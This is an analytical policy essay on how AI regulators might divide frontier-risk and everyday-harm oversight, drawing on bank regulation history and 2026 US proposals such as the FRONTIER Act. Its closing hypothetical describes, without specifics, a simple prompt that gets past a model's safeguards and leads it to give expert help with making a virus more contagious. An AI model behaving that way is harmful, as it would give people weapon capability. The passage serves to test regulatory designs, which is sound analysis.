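Since August 2026 the EU's AI Office has supervised both the most capable AI models and many of the everyday products that their developers build on them. An official who spends a week testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon cannot spend the same week on complaints about a misleading chatbot. Economists have studied what happens when one employee has two jobs that compete for time, and governments have tried both combining and separating such jobs in financial regulation.

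### Two tasks for the same staff

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute over whether to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. A bonus encourages teachers to work harder on the basic skills that tests measure, but it also encourages them to neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which tests miss. An employer may therefore do better to pay a fixed salary, even when it can measure one of the tasks perfectly.

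Suppose a regulator has two inspectors and two tasks: resolving complaints and looking for hidden flaws that could cause a disaster. Managers can count the complaints resolved but cannot measure the search for flaws. Assume that *h* hours a week on a task are worth $100 × √*h* to the public, so quadrupling the hours doubles the value. On a fixed salary, each inspector works 32 hours a week and divides them as the manager asks. With a bonus for each complaint resolved, an inspector assigned both tasks works 36 hours but spends them all on complaints.

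| Arrangement | Weekly hours on complaints | Weekly hours on hidden flaws | Weekly value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both inspectors do both tasks, fixed salary | 32 | 32 | $1,131 |
| Both inspectors do both tasks, bonus for complaints | 72 | 0 | $849 |
| One inspector per task, bonus for complaints | 36 | 32 | $1,166 |

The bonus adds eight hours of work but reduces the total value of the work by a quarter. Giving each inspector one task solves the problem. Holmstrom and Milgrom reach the same conclusion in their more general model, where one worker should take the tasks that are easiest to measure and another the hardest. But separating the tasks is worth only $34 a week more than paying fixed salaries, and the bonus could easily cost more than that. Separating the tasks matters much more if the employer cannot avoid rewarding the measured task.

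Legislatures often can't avoid giving one regulator both jobs. In *Too Many Things to Do*, Biber (2009) applies the model to federal agencies, which Congress rewards and punishes through budgets, powers and hearings. The US Forest Service, for example, must both supply timber and protect wildlife. Officials can easily measure timber, but rare animals are often hard even to find. Biber expects an agency to neglect a hard-to-measure goal when it conflicts with one that is easier to measure. This can happen even when officials share Congress's aims and no industry has captured them.

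In the model, a regulator may neglect either frontier risks or diffuse harms, depending on which is harder to measure. A regulator can go decades without a disaster to count, but the harm from a biased hiring program may go unrecorded too. For one to be neglected, the two tasks must also compete for the regulator's effort. If work on one makes the other easier, rewarding the measured task can help both.

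*Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018) tests part of this on a broad set of US federal agencies. Agencies with more programmes performed worse, largely because they were more likely to have to both support and restrain the same people or organisations, as the Atomic Energy Commission did with reactor builders. This is stronger evidence against having one agency promote and regulate an industry than against having it regulate two kinds of harm, because a regulator that polices an AI developer over both weapons and discrimination is restraining it in both cases.

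### American banks before and after 2008

Before the 2008 financial crisis, the federal agencies that checked whether American banks were financially sound also enforced consumer protection rules against them. The collapse of a large bank resembles a frontier risk because it can bring down other banks and cause a recession. An unfair overdraft fee is a diffuse harm that costs each customer a few dollars.

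Supervisors could track a bank's soundness through its capital and profits, but they had no comparable figure for what borrowers lost to misleading mortgages. Protecting borrowers also seemed to conflict with keeping banks sound, since high fees and expensive loans raised profits and made a bank look safer. Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor at Harvard, was among the critics who thought regulators put consumers second, and in 2007 she proposed a separate agency to protect them. The Federal Reserve's record supports her view. In 1994 Congress gave it the power to ban unfair mortgage lending, but it did not issue broad rules until July 2008, after the market for risky mortgages had collapsed.

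The multitask model is only one explanation for this delay. The Federal Reserve's leaders were sceptical of regulation in general, and some other supervisors depended on fees from banks that could switch to a rival supervisor. Supervisors also did badly at the task they supposedly favoured, as hundreds of banks failed during and after the crisis. Over several years the two goals supported each other, because mortgages that borrowers could not repay also ruined lenders. Supervisors who looked only at the current year's profits would have seen more conflict between the goals than there was.

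In 2010 Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) and gave it most of the consumer protection work. Unlike other federal agencies, the CFPB gets its money directly from the Federal Reserve when its director asks for it (ABA Banking Journal, *Court rules that administration must request CFPB funding*, 2026). This spares the bureau an annual budget fight in Congress, but it doesn't protect the bureau from a director who wants to close it.

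In February 2025 Russell Vought, the CFPB's acting director, announced plans to cut its staff by 90%. The employees' union sued, and federal judge Amy Berman Jackson blocked the mass dismissals in March. Vought later said he would not request the bureau's next funding. The administration argued that the CFPB could draw only on the Federal Reserve's profits, and ConsumerAffairs' *Signs of life at comatose consumer watchdog agency* reports that the Federal Reserve had been running at a loss since 2022. Jackson rejected the argument at the end of 2025 as a "transparent attempt to starve the CFPB of funding".

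The administration tried again in March 2026 with a plan to cut the staff from 1,174 to 556. In June, an appeals court refused to consider the plan and sent the case back to Jackson (ABA Banking Journal, *Court declines to consider request to cut CFPB workforce*, 2026). But the administration had other ways to weaken the bureau. *Federal court blocks Trump from enacting new plans to slash consumer watchdog* (Cai, 2026) reports that the CFPB told all its staff in May that it would reassign them to Washington, which was likely to make many resign, and that President Trump then nominated a vocal critic to run the bureau.

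Olson's theory fits the CFPB's troubles well. Banks had strong reasons to oppose the bureau, while most of the consumers it helped had never heard of it, as ConsumerAffairs points out. Trump and other officials, however, see the bureau as a politicised burden on business. The case of one agency under one president is limited evidence that agencies dealing with diffuse harms are unusually exposed to political attack, particularly as Trump also dismissed a nuclear safety commissioner.

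Keeping consumer protection with the bank supervisors might not have saved it either. New leaders could have moved inspectors to other work without closing anything, and few people would have noticed. Because Congress had created the CFPB by law, the union could ask a court to keep it open, and 21 states and the District of Columbia could sue over its funding. Although a separate agency is an easier target, its opponents will find it harder to weaken without anyone noticing.

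### Britain's twin peaks

Britain also began with a combined regulator, the Financial Services Authority (FSA). In 2013 the government replaced it with two bodies, an arrangement called "twin peaks" that Australia had adopted in 1998. The Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, supervises the soundness of banks and insurers. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how financial firms treat their customers and behave in markets.

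The FSA neglected the opposite task from American supervisors. In its 2011 report on the failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland, it acknowledged that before the crisis it had paid too little attention to banks' capital and access to cash because the treatment of customers was a higher priority. Even so, it was not especially good at protecting customers. Banks sold unsuitable payment protection insurance for years and eventually paid about £38 billion in compensation. The British and American cases suggest that a combined regulator can neglect either kind of harm, though politicians in both countries also wanted light regulation at the time.

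The two British bodies still have to work together. A new bank needs the consent of both, so the slower one can delay its application. If the FCA plans an action that could endanger financial stability, the Prudential Regulation Authority can order it not to proceed. Parliament therefore decided in advance that financial stability should take priority in a serious conflict.

The results since 2013 do not clearly favour the split. No major British bank has collapsed, but international rules now require banks to hold much more capital, and collapses are rare enough that a little over a decade without one is weak evidence. Concentrating on conduct gave the FCA one less reason to neglect it, but the FCA has still had serious failures. London Capital & Finance, which sold risky bonds to more than 11,000 people, collapsed in 2019, and an independent inquiry led by the retired judge Elizabeth Gloster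 found that the FCA had not supervised the firm effectively. In Australia, a royal commission concluded in 2019 that the conduct regulator was too reluctant to take companies to court, but still recommended keeping twin peaks.

### What separation loses

A combined regulator can use the same information twice. An examiner who reads a bank's loan files to see whether borrowers can repay may also notice that the bank misled them. A test of how easily users can get around an AI model's safeguards is relevant to both biological weapons and everyday scams. Separate regulators would each have to arrange that test.

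A combined regulator also has more leverage. When a bank asks to merge with another, American supervisors can consider its record of lending in poorer neighbourhoods. A regulator that can delay an AI model's release would get quicker answers to its questions about discrimination. Officials could abuse this power by holding up a safe model to win an unrelated concession.

Biber thinks splitting goals between agencies is often impractical because the goals overlap. For example, it would be silly to have different agencies in charge of logging, mining, grazing and recreation on the same land. They would need a coordinator, who would face the same choice between goals that the original agency did. *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* warns that even separating the tasks within one agency can lead to neglected goals or poor coordination.

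Another agency can instead watch over the neglected goal. In Biber's weaker version, it can only comment, much as US accident investigators can only make recommendations to the aviation regulator. In the stronger version, it can block a decision. Under the Endangered Species Act, for example, federal agencies must consult the Fish and Wildlife Service about projects that might drive a species to extinction, and citizens can sue to enforce the law. The stronger version protects the goal better but leads to more lawsuits and delay.

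Congress has also changed agencies from within. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 required them to analyse the environmental effects of their major projects, and many hired environmental specialists to do this, who cared about different things from the engineers and foresters already there. By 2002 agencies were producing about 500 full impact statements and 50,000 shorter assessments a year. A legislature that wanted a frontier AI regulator to take discrimination seriously could get some of the same benefit with less paperwork by requiring it to employ specialists in discrimination.

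### Do warnings of catastrophe distract from everyday harms?

Some critics of AI safety campaigns fear that talk of human extinction draws attention away from harms that AI already causes. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this, the first with 3,000 Americans, the second with 3,000 people split evenly between Britain and the United States, and the third with 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five news headlines and opening lines about existential risk, others read about immediate harms or AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing.

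On a five-point scale, the existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings for immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, although the 0.12-point increase was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

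One exception came in the second experiment, where people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed significance after the same correction. In the larger third experiment, the estimate was instead a small, insignificant increase. The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people dismiss present harms, but they don't measure the effect of years of such coverage.

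The findings also cannot settle the question for regulators. A person can become more worried about two dangers at once, but an agency with a fixed budget cannot assign the same inspector to both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly says that the findings leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulatory attention.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) is slightly more relevant because it examines policy debate. It finds that attention to current harms has not fallen and in some cases has grown. But overall interest in AI was growing quickly, so attention to current harms could have risen even as its share fell. To find out whether regulators face a trade-off, researchers would need to compare the staff and money regulators assign to each kind of harm over time.

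Britain made such a choice in February 2025, when the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would concentrate on serious security risks, not on bias or freedom of speech. The institute's staff was limited, and ministers chose to have it study frontier risks. Warnings about extinction may not have caused the change, but a survey of public attitudes would miss this kind of trade-off.

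### When small harms add up

The case for a clean split is weaker if diffuse harms can lead to a catastrophe. Kasirzadeh illustrates this with an imagined world in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, disinformation has destroyed public trust, and criminals can easily hack household devices. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets collapse, riots spread, and governments are too distrusted and divided to restore order. A healthier society might have recovered from the same attack.

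A regulator that looks only at the attack could miss a rise in the overall risk. Suppose the chance of such an attack is 1% a year, and the chance that society would fail to recover from one is also 1%. The chance of an unrecoverable collapse is then 1 in 10,000 a year. Now suppose a frontier regulator halves the chance of an attack, but everyday harms raise the chance of failing to recover to 20%. The regulator has succeeded at its own task, but the chance of an unrecoverable collapse has risen tenfold, to 1 in 1,000 a year.

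In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) makes the main reply to both Kasirzadeh and *Gradual Disempowerment*, objecting that their scenarios include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that corrects them. People notice harm, argue about its causes and organise against it. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers demanded rules on AI in 2023. A society is therefore unlikely to slide towards collapse without serious opposition, and countries will probably respond in different ways.

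The objection is persuasive against any claim that current trends naturally lead to collapse, but it gives less reassurance that people will correct the harm in time. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived, and expects conflict over AI to be disruptive itself. People are also more likely to resist a harm they can see, such as losing a job, than one they cannot. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) argues that harms from repeated everyday use get less attention because no single event clearly breaks a rule. Opposition may therefore be weakest against the harms a regulator most needs to find.

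Kasirzadeh proposes dividing the work rather than giving it all to one regulator. Development of the most advanced AI would be controlled centrally, while a network of other bodies would monitor particular sectors and share what they find. She compares these bodies to financial regulators that watch for risks building up across the whole system.

Britain's financial reforms included a body of this kind. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee works alongside the country's two financial regulators and looks for dangers that would not show up in any single firm's accounts. The head of the FCA sits on it. The committee can use figures on debt, house prices and bank capital that economists have collected for decades, whereas an AI equivalent would first have to decide what to measure.

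## Which AI regulators have been proposed, and how fast and accountable would they be?

Most AI regulators that Americans have recently proposed would deal mainly with frontier risks and leave diffuse harms to states, courts or existing agencies. The proposals differ on whether a company would need permission to release a model, how quickly officials could stop it, and who could overrule them.

### An industry body modelled on FINRA

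On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a body for AI similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. The industry funds FINRA, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it.

Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that developers would at first share their models with the watchdog voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Hassabis hoped to have the watchdog running before the end of the year. Once the process had been shown to work, developers would have to take part to release a model in the United States. Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026) adds that the watchdog could coordinate a slowdown in development if it found major risks.

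Demis Hassabis's proposal for a "FINRA for AI" soon won support from the heads of Microsoft, Block and Box, according to Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026). Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei preferred a stronger regulator, a federal agency like the FAA with the power, from its first day, to block a release.

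Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* for the Council on Foreign Relations, think a FINRA-style body could work but raise several objections. Industry funding could make it too lenient. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies paid the agencies that rated their bonds, and the ratings turned out far too generous. Companies also currently decide, one release at a time, what outside testers may see, so even an independent tester can miss whatever a company holds back. The public might also distrust a body that tests for the dangers companies and security agencies fear but ignores jobs, privacy and inequality.

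Their remedy is to split the work. Neutral money would pay for writing the standards, companies would pay for shared testing tools, and public-interest institutions would do the testing. Each company would commit to several years of funding and access in a single agreement, so that it could not quietly withdraw either. Public-interest groups would have reserved seats, and the body would set aside money to assess effects on people's rights. This would reduce the conflict of interest, but the neutral money would have to come from outside the industry. A legal duty to give access would also be firmer than an agreement.

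The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects to giving public power to a private body. Congress generally cannot let a private organisation coerce companies unless public officials keep the final say. Stock exchanges largely governed themselves after 1934, but Congress gave the SEC much more control in 1975 after self-regulation left gaps. More recently, a federal appeals court concluded that FINRA probably could not use a fast-track process to expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the case. An AI body that could block a release would face similar demands for review, which might leave it little faster than a government agency.

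Cato would instead create several private testing bodies, each supervised by an existing agency. One for cybersecurity might answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and one for biology to the Department of Health and Human Services. Only the government could block a release, which is sensible. But because testing would be divided by subject, a general-purpose model would have to satisfy several bodies, and its release would wait for the slowest of them.

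### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. It would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing office in the Commerce Department, a statutory basis and $100 million a year for three years. The centre would license independent verification organisations, private bodies that assess AI developers. Every developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to hire one, according to the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office. The summary lists no power to suspend a dangerous model.

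The draft does more about diffuse harms than most rival proposals. Employers would have to disclose when AI was a substantial factor in a mass layoff, and the Labor Department would publish forecasts for at least 15 occupations that AI might affect. These measures would make harm to workers easier to see but do little to prevent it.

The draft could have gone to as many as eight House committees if its sponsors had filed it as one bill, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). They split it into several bills instead, and none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Divided authority can therefore slow the creation of a regulator as well as its decisions.

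The safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would license IVOs and write rules through notice and comment within 180 days. But the emergency power would belong to the Secretary of Commerce, who must consult the under secretary and may then ignore the advice. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets out these steps:

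1. The Secretary makes a preliminary finding that a model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk" and orders the developer to suspend or restrict it. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this, with written reasons, if the danger is too close.
2. The Secretary sends the order to Congress within three days.
3. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide the case within 30 days of the request.
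4. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To continue the suspension, the Secretary must issue a final order with full written findings, which lasts 90 days and needs fresh findings for each renewal.
5. The developer can challenge a final order in a federal court in Washington, D.C.

If the Secretary does nothing, the order ends. This protects developers from an official who stalls, but an understaffed department could let a dangerous model back onto the market by missing a deadline.

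The Act would have partly improved the handling of Fable 5, the Anthropic model that Commerce forced offline in June. Anthropic would have received the preliminary reasons for the order and the conditions for lifting it, and could have demanded a decision within 14 days on whether to lift it. However, courts could not have reviewed a provisional order before a final one, except on constitutional grounds. The controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, so under the Act they could have begun and ended before any court considered the evidence.

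Officials could no longer use other laws, such as export controls, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. They might still use those laws if they gave a different reason, such as a hostile government's access to the model.

The Secretary would also have more discretion than the word "imminent" suggests. The Act defines catastrophic risk in almost the same way as SB 53, and an imminent one as "present or impending", but a risk can be present long before any harm is close.

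The under secretary would be less agile in deciding which models to cover. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the under secretary could raise the computing threshold of 10^26 operations but not lower it. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with a tenth of the computing power, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them.

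### Can private assessors do the checking?

Both House proposals depend on IVOs, but Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that no independent market for this work exists yet. The group wants the government to do the checking at first and gradually hand it over to private assessors. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a similar federal blueprint from OpenAI because its audits and tests for severe risks rely on methods that nobody has developed.

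The FRONTIER Act allows for this by not requiring the largest developers to have an IVO until a year after the under secretary has licensed one with room for clients. If the licensing rules took the full 180 days, the requirement would take effect no sooner than about 18 months after the Act became law. If no organisation qualified, it would never take effect.

IVOs would also be immune from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had assessed. They could lose their licences if those models turned out to be unsafe, unless they had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. This would give them a reason to report problems, but a licence is worth much less than the damage a catastrophe could cause.

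California already has a law on IVOs. SB 813, which became law on 9 September 2026, gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to carry out its duties for choosing and regulating them, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The agency must also hold working groups to get outside views on standards. The law covers AI systems as well as models, so it could help with diffuse harms such as biased hiring programs.

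The main objection to SB 813 is that it has little force. The system is voluntary, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. An early version gave developers a reason to volunteer, because courts would have presumed that the maker of a certified model had taken reasonable care, but legislators removed that benefit. Supporters can fairly reply that a voluntary system lets California learn which assessors and methods work before anyone has to rely on them.

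### Regulating companies, or preparing first

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball, who opposes a central AI regulator, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, suggested regulating the largest developers as companies instead of individual models or uses. A rule that applies when a company releases a model can miss dangers that arise earlier, such as the theft of an unreleased model or its misuse by the company's own staff. A rule triggered by a company's spending on AI research would also go out of date more slowly than one triggered by the computing power used to train a single model.

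Rules based on a developer's revenue and spending could miss a small company that builds something dangerous cheaply, which DeepSeek's low-cost training run suggests is possible. The FRONTIER Act uses computing power to decide which models count as frontier models, and revenue and spending to decide which developers have the heaviest duties. Those duties also cover a developer's internal use of its models.

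Winter and Bullock's approach, "radical optionality", would build up staff, testing and information before introducing most strict rules. Its weakness is different, in that officials might spot a danger but, like Britain's AI Security Institute, have no power to stop it. A government could guard against this by combining the early investment in staff with a narrow emergency power.

The table compares the six designs.

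| Design | Who decides | Trigger | Speed | Who can review the decision | Diffuse harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA-style body | Industry-funded body, under federal supervision | A planned release | Up to 30 days of testing | Federal supervisor, then courts | Little, unless its founders add them |
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk | Hours or days | The Secretary within 30 days of a request, then a court | Mostly left to states |
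| Great American AI Act | Licensed IVOs report, and courts impose penalties | A breach of the developer's duties | After the fact, with incident reports within 15 days | Courts | Data on jobs and notices about layoffs |
| SB 813 | California designates IVOs, and developers choose whether to use them | A developer volunteers | State preparations due by 2028 | No binding decision to review | Possible, but voluntary |
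| Entity-based regulation | Depends on the law | The developer's size or spending | Continuous supervision | Depends on the law | Possible, but not the main aim |
| Radical optionality | Government, once it has better evidence | New information | Slow to restrict, but better prepared | Depends on later laws | Better information, but few immediate duties |

### State laws and the new Congress

The most contested question in Washington is whether a federal AI law should override state ones. The Great American AI Act would block state laws on the development of AI models for three years. The FRONTIER Act covers fewer subjects (disclosure, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risks), but its override has no expiry date. The *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, lists California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act among the state laws the act would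 override.

Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the three-year override of state laws a "generational mistake" in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), arguing that it would turn a minimum level of protection into a maximum. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that 203 state lawmakers from 42 states also opposed the override, fearing that companies would use it in court against other state laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI yet proposed, but thought the override would make the draft do more harm than good.

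Supporters of the override reply that fifty sets of rules would burden American companies and help China. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, made this case in FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The argument is stronger against state laws that impose conflicting duties than against SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which are very similar. Both House proposals would leave states free to regulate how people use AI, so states could still act on many diffuse harms.

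A more practical problem is that the FRONTIER Act's override of state laws would take effect immediately, while large developers would have a year to publish the safety plans the Act requires. For up to a year, a developer might not have to follow a plan under either state or federal law. Congress could fix this by keeping the state laws in force until the federal duties begin.

Trahan has since moved towards the critics. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that Trahan released a summary on 19 November of a new version that would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) says this version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead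 without him.

The November elections gave Democrats at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. Bills that do not pass before the new Congress meets in January will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Most bills also need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans to join them. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 House votes and 67 Senate votes if everyone votes. President Trump may well be hostile to the bills. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* reports that in September he called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax".

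Democrats also disagree about who should be in charge. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders oppose a special House panel on AI because it would take work from their own committees. Rival bills would also divide authority among agencies. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order shutdowns after certain catastrophic incidents. If Congress passed both that bill and the FRONTIER Act without reconciling them, it could be unclear to a developer which Secretary's order was valid.

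### Legal limits on a fast regulator

American courts can also stop a regulator that acts quickly under a vague law. Under the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court applied in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency needs clear authorization from Congress before it claims power over a matter of vast economic or political importance. An order against a leading AI model could be such a matter, so it would be risky to base the order on an old export statute. The FRONTIER Act would reduce that risk by explicitly granting the power to suspend models. But a law that only told a regulator to "manage AI risks" might not support a pause on all advanced training.

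*Loper Bright*, the 2024 decision that ended courts' deference to agencies' readings of the law, also limits regulators' discretion. Under the FRONTIER Act, judges would decide for themselves what "impending" means. They would give the Secretary more freedom to weigh technical evidence, because they could overturn a final order on its facts only if it was arbitrary or an abuse of discretion. The Supreme Court accepted in *Loper Bright* that Congress can expressly leave some choices to an agency, so lawmakers who want a regulator to update its thresholds should say so in the statute.

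*Trump v. Slaughter* concerns whether Congress can stop a president from dismissing the members of an independent commission without a good reason. In September 2025 the Supreme Court let Trump's dismissal of Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, take effect while it considered the case. The issue matters little for the FRONTIER Act because a president can already dismiss the Secretary of Commerce at will. It matters more for a FINRA-style body supervised by the SEC, because a company the president dislikes has less reason to trust the SEC if the president can replace its members at will.

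These doctrines favour narrow powers that Congress has spelled out, but narrow powers go out of date sooner. Regulating a fast-moving technology therefore requires a legislature willing to revisit those powers often.

### A dangerous capability found three days before release

Suppose a developer has $10 billion in revenue, spends even more than that on AI, and plans to release a model on Friday morning. On Tuesday morning, an outside tester finds a simple prompt that gets around the model's safeguards, and the model then gives expert help with making a virus more contagious.

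Under the FRONTIER Act, the tester would probably work for the developer's IVO. An IVO that identifies an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary as soon as practicable, and within 72 hours. An IVO that took all 72 hours would send its warning just as the model went on sale. If it reported the risk on Tuesday, the Secretary could hear the developer's side on Wednesday and suspend the release on Thursday. If the developer then fixed the flaw in a week and asked for the order to be lifted, the Secretary could take another 14 days to answer, so the release would be about three weeks late.

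The FRONTIER Act would work less well if the developer's own staff found the flaw. Developers would have to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours, but that term covers events such as stolen models, harm and loss of control, not a dangerous ability discovered in testing. *Congress moves at tech pace*, another LessWrong post, points out that the Act omits the whistleblower rules in the earlier draft, so an employee who warned the government anyway would have little protection. The developer would have to follow its own safety plan, but the government might discover a breach only after the release.

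A FINRA-style body in its voluntary stage could ask the developer to wait but could not force it to. Most companies would probably agree, since knowingly releasing such a model would invite lawsuits. But Anthropic and the government disagreed sharply over how dangerous the flaw in Fable 5 was, and a developer racing a competitor might insist its safeguards were good enough.

Once participation became compulsory, the result would depend on whether the model could be released if nobody made a decision by Friday. If every model needed the body's certificate, the body could stop this one by withholding the certificate, then issue it on the day the fix passed its tests. If a model could go on sale unless the body blocked it, and a federal supervisor had to approve the block first, three days might not be enough to stop the release.

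The certificate looks best in this example, but every harmless model would have to wait for one too. If one model in 50 had such a flaw and each review added 30 days, catching one dangerous model would take 1,500 days of delay across all 50. The delay would be shorter if the body tested models while developers ran their own final checks. The FRONTIER Act would delay only the flagged model, by about 21 days, if somebody flagged it in time. Congress could make that more likely by requiring developers to report dangerous test results immediately and by placing an automatic hold of a few days on any model an IVO flags, while the Secretary decides.
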